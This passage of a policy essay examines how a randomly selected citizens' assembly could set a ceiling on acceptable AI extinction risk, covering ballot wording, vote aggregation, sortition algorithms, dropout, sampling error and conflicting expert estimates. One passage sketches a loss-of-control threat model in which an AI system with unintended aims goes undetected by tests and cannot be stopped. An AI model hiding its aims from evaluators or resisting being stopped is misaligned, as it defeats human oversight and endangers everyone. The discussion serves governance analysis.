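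Members could instead say yes with conditions, such as that an outside inspector can halt the release. The commissioner may then claim acceptance only while the conditions hold. A commissioner could abuse this by quoting the yes and leaving out the conditions, which is easier if they are vague. A condition such as "adequate safeguards" lets the developer decide what is adequate. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The statement with the most support, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

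A risk ceiling can be set before any particular model is up for decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than the usual capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities. In conventional risk management, too, organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). AI developers don't always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred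 only to "severe public safety risks".

A ceiling lets the commissioner claim that the public tolerates a whole class of systems, including some that don't exist yet. This is less specific than permission for one model, but it lasts longer. However, a ceiling on each model's risk doesn't limit the total. Fifty models a year, each with a risk of 1 in a million, would together carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000. A developer might also count only the risk that its model adds to the risk from its rivals' models.

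A question about pace avoids probabilities. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) offered four answers: accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down, or pause indefinitely. If most members choose to slow down, a government can claim public support for slowing AI progress. But it learns little about how much danger they accept, since slower development can still end in an equally dangerous system, and some members may only want to protect jobs. The question would also have to name something measurable, such as a minimum number of months between major releases, because a company that postpones one release by two weeks has slowed down.

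Finally, members can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, which is how the August post reconciles speed with public control. They might allow a minister to disconnect a model from the internet for 72 hours, but not to read private messages without a court order. Officials who stay within the limits can claim public authority for their actions, but they can't claim that anyone accepted the danger that led to the emergency. A government might declare emergencies too readily or keep renewing them, so the limits should also state who may declare an emergency and when it ends.

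For an assembly that meets once, a ceiling with conditions is probably the most useful of these, because developers release models too often for a separate vote on each. The ceiling need not be a single number. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disliked a single limit for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and preferred different limits for different harms (1.22). They also supported an upper limit, above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), and a lower limit, below which no further safeguards are necessary (0.91). Between the two, they supported requiring developers to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). An assembly could set both limits. This would answer much of Amodei's objection to treating AI as dice with fixed odds, since developers would have to keep lowering any risk that fell between the limits.

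The experts were less keen on hearing from the public (0.66) than from academic institutions (1.43), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute much. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable.

### Very small probabilities

Members can't set a sensible ceiling unless they understand the number in it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people ten example probabilities, including that of a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

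Neither answer is obviously the real one. A list that includes 1 in 10 million may lower people's estimates, just as a percentage scale raises them. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's experts, most of whom already held considered views. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, the effect may also matter less in an assembly, whose members have time to form such views.

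The institute asked people what they expected, but their answers about what they would tolerate may be just as unsteady. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers told members of the public their ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer. When asked what would count as a high risk, participants gave answers from 0.5% to 60%, and over half were unclear about why they had chosen their number. One man was relieved that his result seemed low, and then asked, "is it a low number?"

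The way a probability is written can affect how people judge it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies, such as "5 out of every 100 people", may work better than percentages for chances below 1%. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. An assembly following this advice would choose between 100 in a million and 1 in a million, rather than between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. But *Beyond Fracture Probability* notes that people tend to look at the first number and neglect the second. A risk of 100 in a million may therefore feel larger than 1 in 10,000.

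Frequencies also describe extinction risk poorly. "One person in every million" describes 8,000 deaths across the world, whereas a 1 in a million chance of extinction means that almost certainly no one dies, but all eight billion people could. Members could imagine a million copies of the world, with everyone dying in one of them, but that is hard to draw. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* explains that pictures made of small icons can't easily show tiny probabilities because they would need too many icons. Logarithmic scales can fit such numbers on a page, but it isn't clear that people can judge the relative sizes of risks from them.

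The way a question describes the harm can also affect the answer. In a survey of anaesthesia patients in Singapore, *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making* found that people perceived a risk as greater when the question named the complication than when it related the same probability to a life event. An assembly might therefore set a higher risk ceiling for "catastrophe" than for "the death of everyone now alive". But more vivid wording doesn't always move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks to jobs and children had the most.

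Earlier questions can also influence the answers to later ones. YouGov compared two polls on whether AI might end humanity. One asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes and raised a pause in AI research only afterwards, while the other asked about the pause first. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of a survey of AI researchers objected to its funding links and the framing of its questions. An AI company or campaign group that drafted an assembly's ballot would meet the same suspicion. One precaution is to publish the draft early and give two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the assembly. If the resulting ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, members should discuss why before they vote.

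### What pollsters have asked

Surveys that ask the public what probability of AI catastrophe it would accept are hard to find, even among the many polls of 2025 and 2026. Pollsters usually ask how fast AI should develop, how worried people are, or how likely they think disaster is. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

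A Politico poll of 2,064 American adults came closer to a risk question, though respondents chose between verbal descriptions instead of numbers. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. At least 15% of respondents therefore saw a moderate risk or worse without asking for a pause. Some of them may be willing to take the risk, but 22% of the whole sample didn't know what to do, and "moderate" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

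Surveys that do use numbers ask how likely people think the harm is, which doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Someone may put the risk at 5% but be willing to accept only 0.01%. The 2024 survey that offered four answers on pace also had a slider for the chance of extinction, but it moved in steps of 1% and so couldn't record 1 in a million. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book that predicts extinction. Before and after the event, they asked attendees how likely they thought extinction or severe disempowerment was, how confident they were in that estimate, and how much priority the problem deserved. The attendees chose to come, so their answers are weak evidence of public opinion.

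A deliberative poll would be a better place to ask about tolerance for AI risk. Stanford held a national one in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, but it dealt with Colorado's AI law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that this law regulates decision-making algorithms. The law does not cover the generative systems behind most fears of catastrophe.

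Economists can calculate a risk tolerance without asking anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut an immediate extinction risk from 10% to zero. That figure is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what people value. Another method infers acceptable risk from everyday activities such as driving. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were neutral about this method (−0.02), and one drawback is that drivers mostly choose their risk.

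### One set of answers, four ceilings

An example of an assembly voting on a ceiling therefore has to use invented figures. Suppose each of 100 members writes down the highest yearly chance of human extinction from AI they would accept in return for AI's benefits. Thirty write zero, 25 write 1 in a million, 25 write 1 in 10,000, and 20 write 1 in 100.

Anyone who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 would presumably accept a smaller one too. So 70 members would accept 1 in a million, 45 would accept 1 in 10,000, and 20 would accept 1 in 100. The ceiling depends on how the organisers combine these answers.

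| Rule | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|
| The most common answer wins | Zero (30 members) |
| A simple majority must accept | 1 in a million (70 accept) |
| Two thirds must accept | 1 in a million (70 accept) |
| Three quarters must accept | No acceptance |
| Three quarters must agree to forbid | 1 in 10,000 (80 forbid 1 in 100, but only 55 forbid 1 in 10,000) |
| The mean of all answers | About 1 in 500 |

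A simple majority and a two-thirds majority give the same result because support drops from 70 to 45 between one option and the next. That partly depends on which options were on the ballot, so whoever lists the options can change the result without changing anyone's mind. If the ballot had included 1 in 100,000, and six of the members who chose 1 in a million had preferred it, the simple majority's ceiling would have been ten times as high.

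The mean is the worst of these rules. It sets the ceiling at (25 × 0.000001 + 25 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.01) ÷ 100, or about 0.002, which is 2,000 times as high as the ceiling that a majority accepts. The 20 most tolerant members account for almost 99% of the total, so the other 80 barely affect the result, though all 80 reject it. The earlier model, with its 0.2% risk, would just pass under this ceiling if its whole risk fell within one year.

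A single member could also distort the mean. If one of the 20 changed her answer from 1 in 100 to certain extinction, the mean would rise to about 1 in 84, whereas under majority rule her exaggeration would not change the result. Deliberative polls often report average answers, which does little harm on a scale from 0 to 10. But when tolerances differ by factors of a hundred, the median is much safer, and here it is 1 in a million.

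Before voting, members should see how yearly risks add up. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1%, and 1 in 100 becomes 63%. The last figure might lead some of the 20 to reconsider.

### From a ceiling to a decision

A ceiling of 1 in a million a year can be applied to a model only once someone has estimated the model's risk. If the developer estimates 1 in 5 million, the model may go ahead, but if an outside evaluator estimates 1 in 2,000, the same model is over the ceiling by a factor of 500. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore largely decides whether the model is allowed. The surveyed experts were worried that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

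The figure can't come from experience either. By a common statistical rule, being 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in a million would require about three million years of operation without a catastrophe, added up over comparable systems. Some insiders' estimates are far above any ceiling in the example. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which is over 1% a year for the technology as a whole.

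The experts took no clear position (0.00) on a strict rule against deploying a system above the limit, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable. They strongly agreed that such a system should face more scrutiny before deployment (1.49). Scrutiny may be enough for an ordinary hazard, but for extinction an assembly could reasonably demand that the highest credible estimate stay below its ceiling. It should write this into its resolution so that the commissioner can't choose a more convenient estimate later.

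A more practical method is to translate the ceiling into capability thresholds. Specialists would work out which abilities would push the risk above the ceiling, and developers would test for those abilities. The experts gave this mild support (0.56). Outsiders can check a test more easily than a probability, although specialists would still have to estimate how much risk each ability brings.

### Supermajorities and defaults

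Extinction is irreversible, which is a good reason to require more than 51 votes to accept a risk of it. The 75% threshold that Kyi and colleagues propose for consent assemblies would block acceptance in the example, where only 70 members accept any risk. The argument is weaker if refusing is also dangerous, for instance because the model would help defend against a more dangerous one already in use. A supermajority rule can then keep the status quo in place even if it is the riskier course.

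A failed vote to accept a risk does not by itself prohibit it. If the law lets developers release models unless an assembly objects, and accepting a risk takes three quarters of the votes, developers can go ahead whether 70 of 100 members vote to accept or only ten do. If the law requires three quarters to forbid a release, developers can impose a risk of 1 in 10,000 even when 55 members reject it.

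The commissioner should therefore announce, before the first session, what will happen if the assembly reaches no verdict. A surgeon doesn't treat a patient's silence as consent to an optional operation, and by that standard the release should wait. This default also gives the developer a reason to answer members' questions promptly, whereas a default of permission rewards stalling. But under a three-quarters rule, 26 members could hold up a medicine that the other 74 want. One compromise is to suspend the release for perhaps six months while parliament decides. If the assembly was setting a ceiling, any earlier ceiling could stay in force until members agree on a new one.

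### Dissent and expiry

The assembly's report should publish the full distribution of answers. "Seventy per cent accept a risk of 1 in a million" and "eighty per cent reject a risk of 1 in 100" describe the same votes, and a minister will quote whichever better supports their position. The thirty members who wrote zero may also have different reasons. Some may believe that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction, while others may doubt that anyone can keep the risk as low as 1 in a million and might accept that ceiling if inspectors had the power to shut a system down. A secret ballot with space for a written reason would let readers distinguish between these objections.

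Permission should also have an expiry date. Permission for one model should lapse when the developer changes the model substantially, while a ceiling could last a few years, since people's attitudes to risk probably change more slowly than AI does. The surveyed experts agreed that thresholds need frequent updating (1.47) and that systems should be checked against them at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a new version comes out (1.30). An expiry date makes the developer ask again, so objectors don't have to campaign for a new vote. Expiry dates are most useful for systems that the developer can still switch off.

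Refusals need a different rule, because a developer that can reapply every month may eventually get a favourable sample. The law could forbid a new vote for two years unless the model or the evidence about its risks has changed substantially, and have someone other than the developer decide whether it has.

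## Selecting the members

In the invented vote on a risk ceiling, 30 of the 100 members would accept no chance of extinction. A second lottery from the same population could easily have seated 22 such people, or 38, and with 38, no ceiling above zero could have won a two-thirds majority. The result depends partly on who receives an invitation letter, who replies and who turns up.

### From the address list to the first weekend

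Organisers need a second lottery, among the volunteers, because so few people accept the invitation. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reports typical response rates between 2% and 5%.

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people at those addresses, 734 answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to come for all four days, and 40 took part. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the group at each stage.

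| Trait | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The second lottery overcorrected for the volunteers' higher level of education but only partly corrected the shortage of right-wing members. These figures also leave out the roughly 6,300 people who never answered. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI. Of those who answered, 87% had already used an AI tool.

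A Finnish mini-public in 2021 lost people at every step too. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* reports that the organisers sent 6,000 postcards and got 261 completed forms and 163 volunteers. They invited all the volunteers, so there was no second lottery, but only 80 confirmed and 74 came. In Germany, towns keep the population registers, so organisers have to choose towns before choosing people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for choosing the towns.

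### Quotas and equal chances

Graduates volunteer more often than other people, so a simple lottery among volunteers would seat too many of them. Organisers prevent this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of members with a given trait. Suppose that 40% of the population are graduates, and that 600 graduates and 200 others volunteer after organisers send 10,000 letters. To match the population, a panel of 100 needs 40 of the 600 graduates and 60 of the 200 others. Each graduate who volunteers then has a 6.7% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 30% chance, whereas a simple lottery would give every volunteer a 12.5% chance.

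The letters went to 4,000 graduates and 6,000 others, and at that point people in both groups had on average a 1% chance of ending up in the assembly. The quota cancels out the difference in how often the two groups volunteer, so it is less unfair to the graduates than it looks.

Real panels have several overlapping quotas, and the chances of selection don't balance so neatly. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used to fill seats one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues found that this gave almost no chance to some volunteers, mainly people with several over-represented traits. For one panel of 110 from a pool of 1,727, equal chances would have given each volunteer 6.4%, but the unluckiest had at most 0.03%. To offset that, such a person would have to be about 200 times as likely as average to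 volunteer, which is impossible when the average is a few per cent.

Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chances first. Suppose five people volunteer for two seats: a young graduate, an old non-graduate, a young non-graduate and two old graduates. The quotas require exactly one graduate and exactly one young person. Only three pairs qualify: the young graduate with the old non-graduate, and the young non-graduate with either of the old graduates. If the organisers tossed a coin between two of these pairs, they would meet the quotas but leave somebody with no chance. LEXIMIN gives each pair a probability of one third, which makes the smallest chance as large as possible. The young non-graduate then has a two in three chance and everyone else has one in three. Reducing her chance would push at least one of the old graduates below one in three.

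If several solutions have the same lowest chance, LEXIMIN chooses the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. A real pool allows too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for them, and keeps adding whichever panel would improve the result most. When no further panel helps, it draws one of the panels at random using those probabilities. In ten real pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had if all volunteers were equally likely to be selected.

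The organisers of an assembly in Michigan converted the probabilities into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw one. Volunteers could see how many of the panels they were on. An assembly on AI risk should copy this, because the losing side will have good reason to suspect a rigged draw.

One weakness of LEXIMIN is that it spreads its probabilities over only a small number of panels, which may all be unbalanced on a trait that has no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, prefer to give every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. This is equivalent to repeatedly drawing a hundred names until a draw meets the quotas. They tested both approaches on real lotteries by deleting one set of quotas, such as those for age, and calculating how often the panel would meet them anyway. In many cases LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting the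 deleted quotas, while their method usually had some.

However, their method is less fair to individuals. Across 47 lotteries, the lowest chance any individual had of being selected averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. They also built a hybrid that aims for LEXIMIN's chances but spreads them over many more panels. It seems the best choice for a vote on AI risk, where opinions not covered by quotas matter a great deal. But it is slow, and they could run it on only 48 of their 86 lotteries.

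### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first session, and some members never arrive. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. As a result, a panel that met every quota when it was drawn may have too many older and more educated members by the first session.

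Organisers often keep alternates ready to replace members who drop out, in some cases a complete duplicate panel. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. Their algorithm then simulates 300 possible groups of dropouts and finds the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When they assumed the estimates were right, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having the whole pool on standby.

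Good estimates of dropout risk are hard to get, though. When the team tested the algorithm on dropouts from three American assemblies, a simpler version that assigned everyone the same risk did best in two of them. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, add that bad weather or a communication failure can keep many members away at once. They also object that the earlier algorithm doesn't try to give volunteers equal chances and often makes some certain to be picked. Their own method chooses a panel that can withstand such disruptions and lets organisers set a minimum and maximum chance for each volunteer. They found that preparing for too much disruption tends to give worse results than preparing for too little.

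An alternate of the same age and schooling as an absent member may hold a different opinion. If five opponents of a release stay at home and their alternates support it, a vote of 52 to 48 against becomes 53 to 47 in favour.

### Who accepts the invitation

People's views on AI can also skew the pool by affecting whether they accept an invitation. Suppose the population is evenly split on AI and the organisers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents. If 10% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents accept, the pool contains 500 supporters and 300 opponents, so 62.5% of it supports AI. If the same gap in acceptance exists among men and women, young and old, and graduates and non-graduates, a panel could match the census on all these traits and still be about 62.5% supporters.

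A proposal that divided people along these lines would almost certainly win before anyone had heard a witness. Support from only 37.5% of the population would be enough to reach half of the pool. The bias could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have a strong reason to give up their weekends.

Higher acceptance rates make this much less serious. If 30% of supporters and 26% of opponents accepted, the gap would still be four points, but supporters would make up only 53.6% of the pool. Paying members and providing childcare may raise acceptance rates. Compulsory service, as with juries, would raise them most, but it would be hard to reconcile with an exercise in consent.

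Fees and childcare may not be enough to attract a representative group of volunteers, as Austria's Good Council shows. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set it up in 2024 to debate the distribution of wealth and decide how to give away €25 million. Her organisers invited 10,000 residents, offered pay, childcare and interpreters, and chose 50 members with an algorithm from Flanigan and colleagues. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, found that the volunteers were still more politically engaged and more in favour of redistribution than the general population. Engelhorn's own views may have attracted some of them. An assembly set up by an AI company or a safety campaign could have the same problem.

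*Reconsidering Diversity*, by Talukder and Paulis, also reports that members of mini-publics in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland were more interested in politics than the public, whatever their social background. Politically engaged people had distinct opinions on the topics under discussion, so overrepresenting them can skew an assembly's opinions.

*Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Austria in which people who took part after a standard invitation differed from the population in their "locus of control", or how far they believed that they control what happens to them. No census records this trait, but it could affect a vote on AI risk, because people who feel in control of their own lives may find it easier to believe that engineers can control a machine. None of this evidence concerns AI, so although it suggests that an assembly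 would have some bias of opinion, it doesn't show which side would gain.

### A quota for attitudes to AI

The organisers could ask volunteers what they think of AI and set quotas for the answers. Revel and Pénigaud quote Fishkin's view that a sample should be "as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes". *Are citizen juries and assemblies on climate change driving democratic climate policymaking?* describes a precedent in Leeds, where the organisers of a climate jury considered attitudes to climate change when selecting its members.

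Most citizens' assemblies don't collect data on attitudes at the start, according to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, which cites Ireland and France. This makes it impossible to tell afterwards whether the members' views were close to public opinion when they began. EPFL asked its respondents how they felt about AI, and 37% were positive and 31% negative. But it selected members by canton, sex, education, age and political orientation, not by their attitude to AI.

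In the example with 800 volunteers, a quota of 50 supporters and 50 opponents would give each supporter who volunteered a 10% chance of a seat and each opponent who volunteered about a 17% chance of one. As with the graduates, everyone who received a letter would have started with a 1% chance.

However, the organisers would need to know how opinion is divided, and a survey that one person in ten answers has its own self-selection problem. They would also have to choose which question to balance the panel on, since balancing it on the pace of AI development might not balance it on tolerance for risk. About a third of the Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll didn't call slower AI development either good or bad, and people like them would need seats too.

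Volunteers could also lie. De Azevedo and Gölz cite earlier work showing that in a large pool, people who misreport their traits can almost guarantee their own selection under LEXIMIN. Organisers can check someone's age against an identity card, but they can't check an opinion. A campaigner who posed as an enthusiast could take an enthusiast's seat and vote against every release. Drawing from all valid panels with equal probability offers better protection under certain assumptions. Asking several questions about technology without revealing which one counts would also help.

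Members who know they were chosen as sceptics may feel obliged to stay sceptical, so the organisers should keep the categories confidential until the final vote. Despite these problems, a rough quota seems worthwhile for a vote on catastrophic risk, because a gap of four points in acceptance rates turned an even split into a majority of more than 60%.

### What a hundred votes can show

Even if everyone drawn in a perfect lottery agreed to serve, the sample could still differ from the population by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 10 percentage points with 100 members and an even split. The table also gives the chance that a proposal with 45% support in the population would win a majority of the sample, and the chance that a group forming 1% of the population would have no members in the sample.

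| Members | Margin of error | A 45% proposal wins | A 1% group is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 21% | 67% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13% | 37% |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 7% | 13% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 1% | Under 1% |

If 52 members out of 100 vote to accept a risk, support in the population could plausibly lie between 42% and 62%. It takes about 60 votes to be reasonably confident that most of the population would agree. A country that accepts a grave AI risk on 52 votes may therefore be doing so only because of who happened to be drawn. The draw can also miss a group that makes up 1% of the population. That group might be people with a disease that only AI is likely to cure, who would have had the most to say for taking the risk.

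Stratification reduces this error only as far as the chosen traits predict the vote. Suppose that 55% of men and 35% of women would accept a certain risk. Fixing the panel at 50 men and 50 women would reduce the margin of error only from 9.75 points to 9.55. A quota on attitudes could reduce it much more. If 85% of AI's supporters and 5% of its opponents would accept the risk, seating 50 of each would reduce the margin to 5.8 points. The gain would be smaller if deliberation changed many people's minds.

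Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, also examine supermajorities as a defence of small panels. In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with them, a practitioner argues that requiring 80% support, together with stratification, changes how the margin of error is calculated. Spada and Peixoto call the idea intriguing. Like the 75% threshold for consent assemblies, the 80% requirement guards against acceptance by luck, since a proposal with 70% support in the population would win at least 80 votes on a random panel of 100 only about 2% of the time. It protects less well against a biased pool. If 10% of supporters and 6% of opponents accept invitations, a proposal with 71% support in the population has 80% support in the pool.

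Spada and Peixoto list group effects as another threat to representativeness. The usual margin-of-error formula assumes that people answer independently, but assembly members spend days talking to one another, and one persuasive person can move a whole table. If votes within tables of eight had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow from 9.8 points to about 12.8, a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.1). Reshuffling the tables spreads this influence around but doesn't remove it. For a decision this serious, a government could run two or three assemblies separately and see whether they reach the same verdict.

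### Compared with an elected chamber

The US House of Representatives, which would have to pass any federal law binding the American frontier developers, shows how far an elected chamber can differ from its voters. The median age of its members is about 57, fewer than three in ten are women, and more than nine in ten have a college degree, compared with fewer than four in ten American adults. Very few came from manual or service jobs. The 40 members of the EPFL assembly included 19 women, eight people under 30 and 15 people with a university-level education. They were less typical in other ways, since most came from households with enough money or a surplus, very few were unemployed, and they voted regularly.

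A lottery alone doesn't make an assembly resemble the population. Lisbon's citizens' assembly had no stratified selection or reserved seats, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that the assembly's members held white-collar jobs more often and had more formal education than the population, much like elected officials.

Age is especially relevant to AI risk, because younger people would live with a yearly risk for longer. At 1 in 10,000 a year, someone with sixty years left faces a total risk of about 0.6%, while someone with twenty years left faces about 0.2%. The younger person would also have longer to enjoy any benefits. An assembly with very few members under 30 could misjudge both the risk and the benefits.

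House members, however, face an election every two years, and voters know their party and some of their opinions. A member who votes to accept a risk has to defend the decision to constituents who would have refused it, whereas assembly members return to private life without facing voters. Elections give voters only weak control over such decisions, since each voter has one vote to cover AI, taxes, health care and everything else. A representative may reasonably expect to lose more support over employment in the next year than over a small chance of catastrophe.

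A narrow majority also means something different in a citizens' assembly than in a legislature. If the House passes a bill by 218 votes to 217, the majority's authority comes from the voters who elected the members, not from the members being a random sample of the public. An assembly relies on its resemblance to the population, and a 51 to 49 vote is too close to show which side the population would take.

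## Informing the members when experts disagree

Members of a panel that matches the population start out knowing about as little about AI as the general public. The organisers choose who teaches them and have perhaps four weekends to prepare them for a vote on the maximum acceptable risk.

### Briefings and witnesses

America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas in September 2019, is a good example of the usual method. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how the organisers prepared the voters to judge 47 policy proposals. A booklet and short videos gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a non-partisan advisory committee checked the material. The voters discussed it in groups of about 13, and each group agreed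 on questions for a panel of experts. Discussions and question sessions of 90 minutes each alternated through the weekend. A citizens' assembly has more time, so its members can also ask for witnesses who aren't on the organisers' list.

Whoever appoints the advisory committee can bias the whole process. On AI risk, the committee needs people from every side of the dispute, including those who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If each of them can veto any sentence, the briefing booklet will contain very little. It would be better to let each side write its own pages and the others add a short reply. The booklet would then be longer and contain contradictions, but the members would see the dispute in the words of people who believe what they are arguing.

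If nine in ten specialists reject an argument, giving it half the time makes it seem much stronger than it is. But dividing the time by how many specialists hold each view requires deciding who counts as a specialist, and people who build AI models have no special knowledge of how governments behave in an emergency. A workable rule is to give the main arguments equal time and tell the members how many specialists hold each view, based on a survey.

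Members also need help asking questions. At the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate, many members felt like pupils at school, and witnesses were not always there to answer them. Witnesses on AI risk should come back for a second weekend, once members have had time to find gaps in the testimony. Opposing witnesses could question each other first, since each knows where the other's case is weak. Witnesses should also say what evidence would change their minds, and who pays them. A witness with shares in a developer gains if the assembly approves a release, and a campaigner's funding may depend on the danger seeming large.

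### A danger with no accident record

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can measure how often they occur, as airlines can by counting crashes per million flights. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face don't show how often one would grow into a catastrophe. Witnesses therefore have to argue from how the systems work and from comparisons with other technologies, and competent people who do this reach very different estimates of the risk.

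It helps if each witness splits the estimate into steps. For example, a loss of control might require that developers build a system able to seize power, that it has aims they didn't intend, that tests fail to reveal those aims, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. A witness who gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 1 in 10,000. One who gives each step 60% gets about 13%, which is 1,300 times as high. The members can then take one step at a time and ask why one witness trusts the tests and the other doesn't. But the method can understate the danger, because it ignores every route to disaster that isn't on the list, such as a terrorist using a model to design a virus, and because a long enough list of steps makes almost any risk look negligible.

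### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) estimated the risk of extinction and tried to persuade one another. In 2023 the institute had people worried about AI debate sceptics for several weeks. That year AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, though critics disputed the survey's framing.

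| Who gave the estimate | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), other wording | 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
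| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group | 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

The wording of the question affected the answers. Researchers asked about losing control of AI gave a higher median estimate than those asked the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction.

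After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the risk from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, a difference of about 170 times. Both groups knew far more about the subject than an assembly's members would, so the members shouldn't be expected to settle the disagreement, but they may not need to. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' estimate comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year and the worried group's to about 1 in 350. Both are well above a ceiling of 1 in a million a year, so members who favour that ceiling could reject the overall risk without deciding whom to believe. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, the answer depends on which group is right, because only the worried group's estimate exceeds it. These estimates cover AI as a whole, and a single model would carry only part of the risk.

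The existing surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. Individual experts still differ widely on the risk, from Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade to Amodei's view that the right choices can make it very small. An assembly should commission a new survey shortly before it meets, with the same wording for every respondent.

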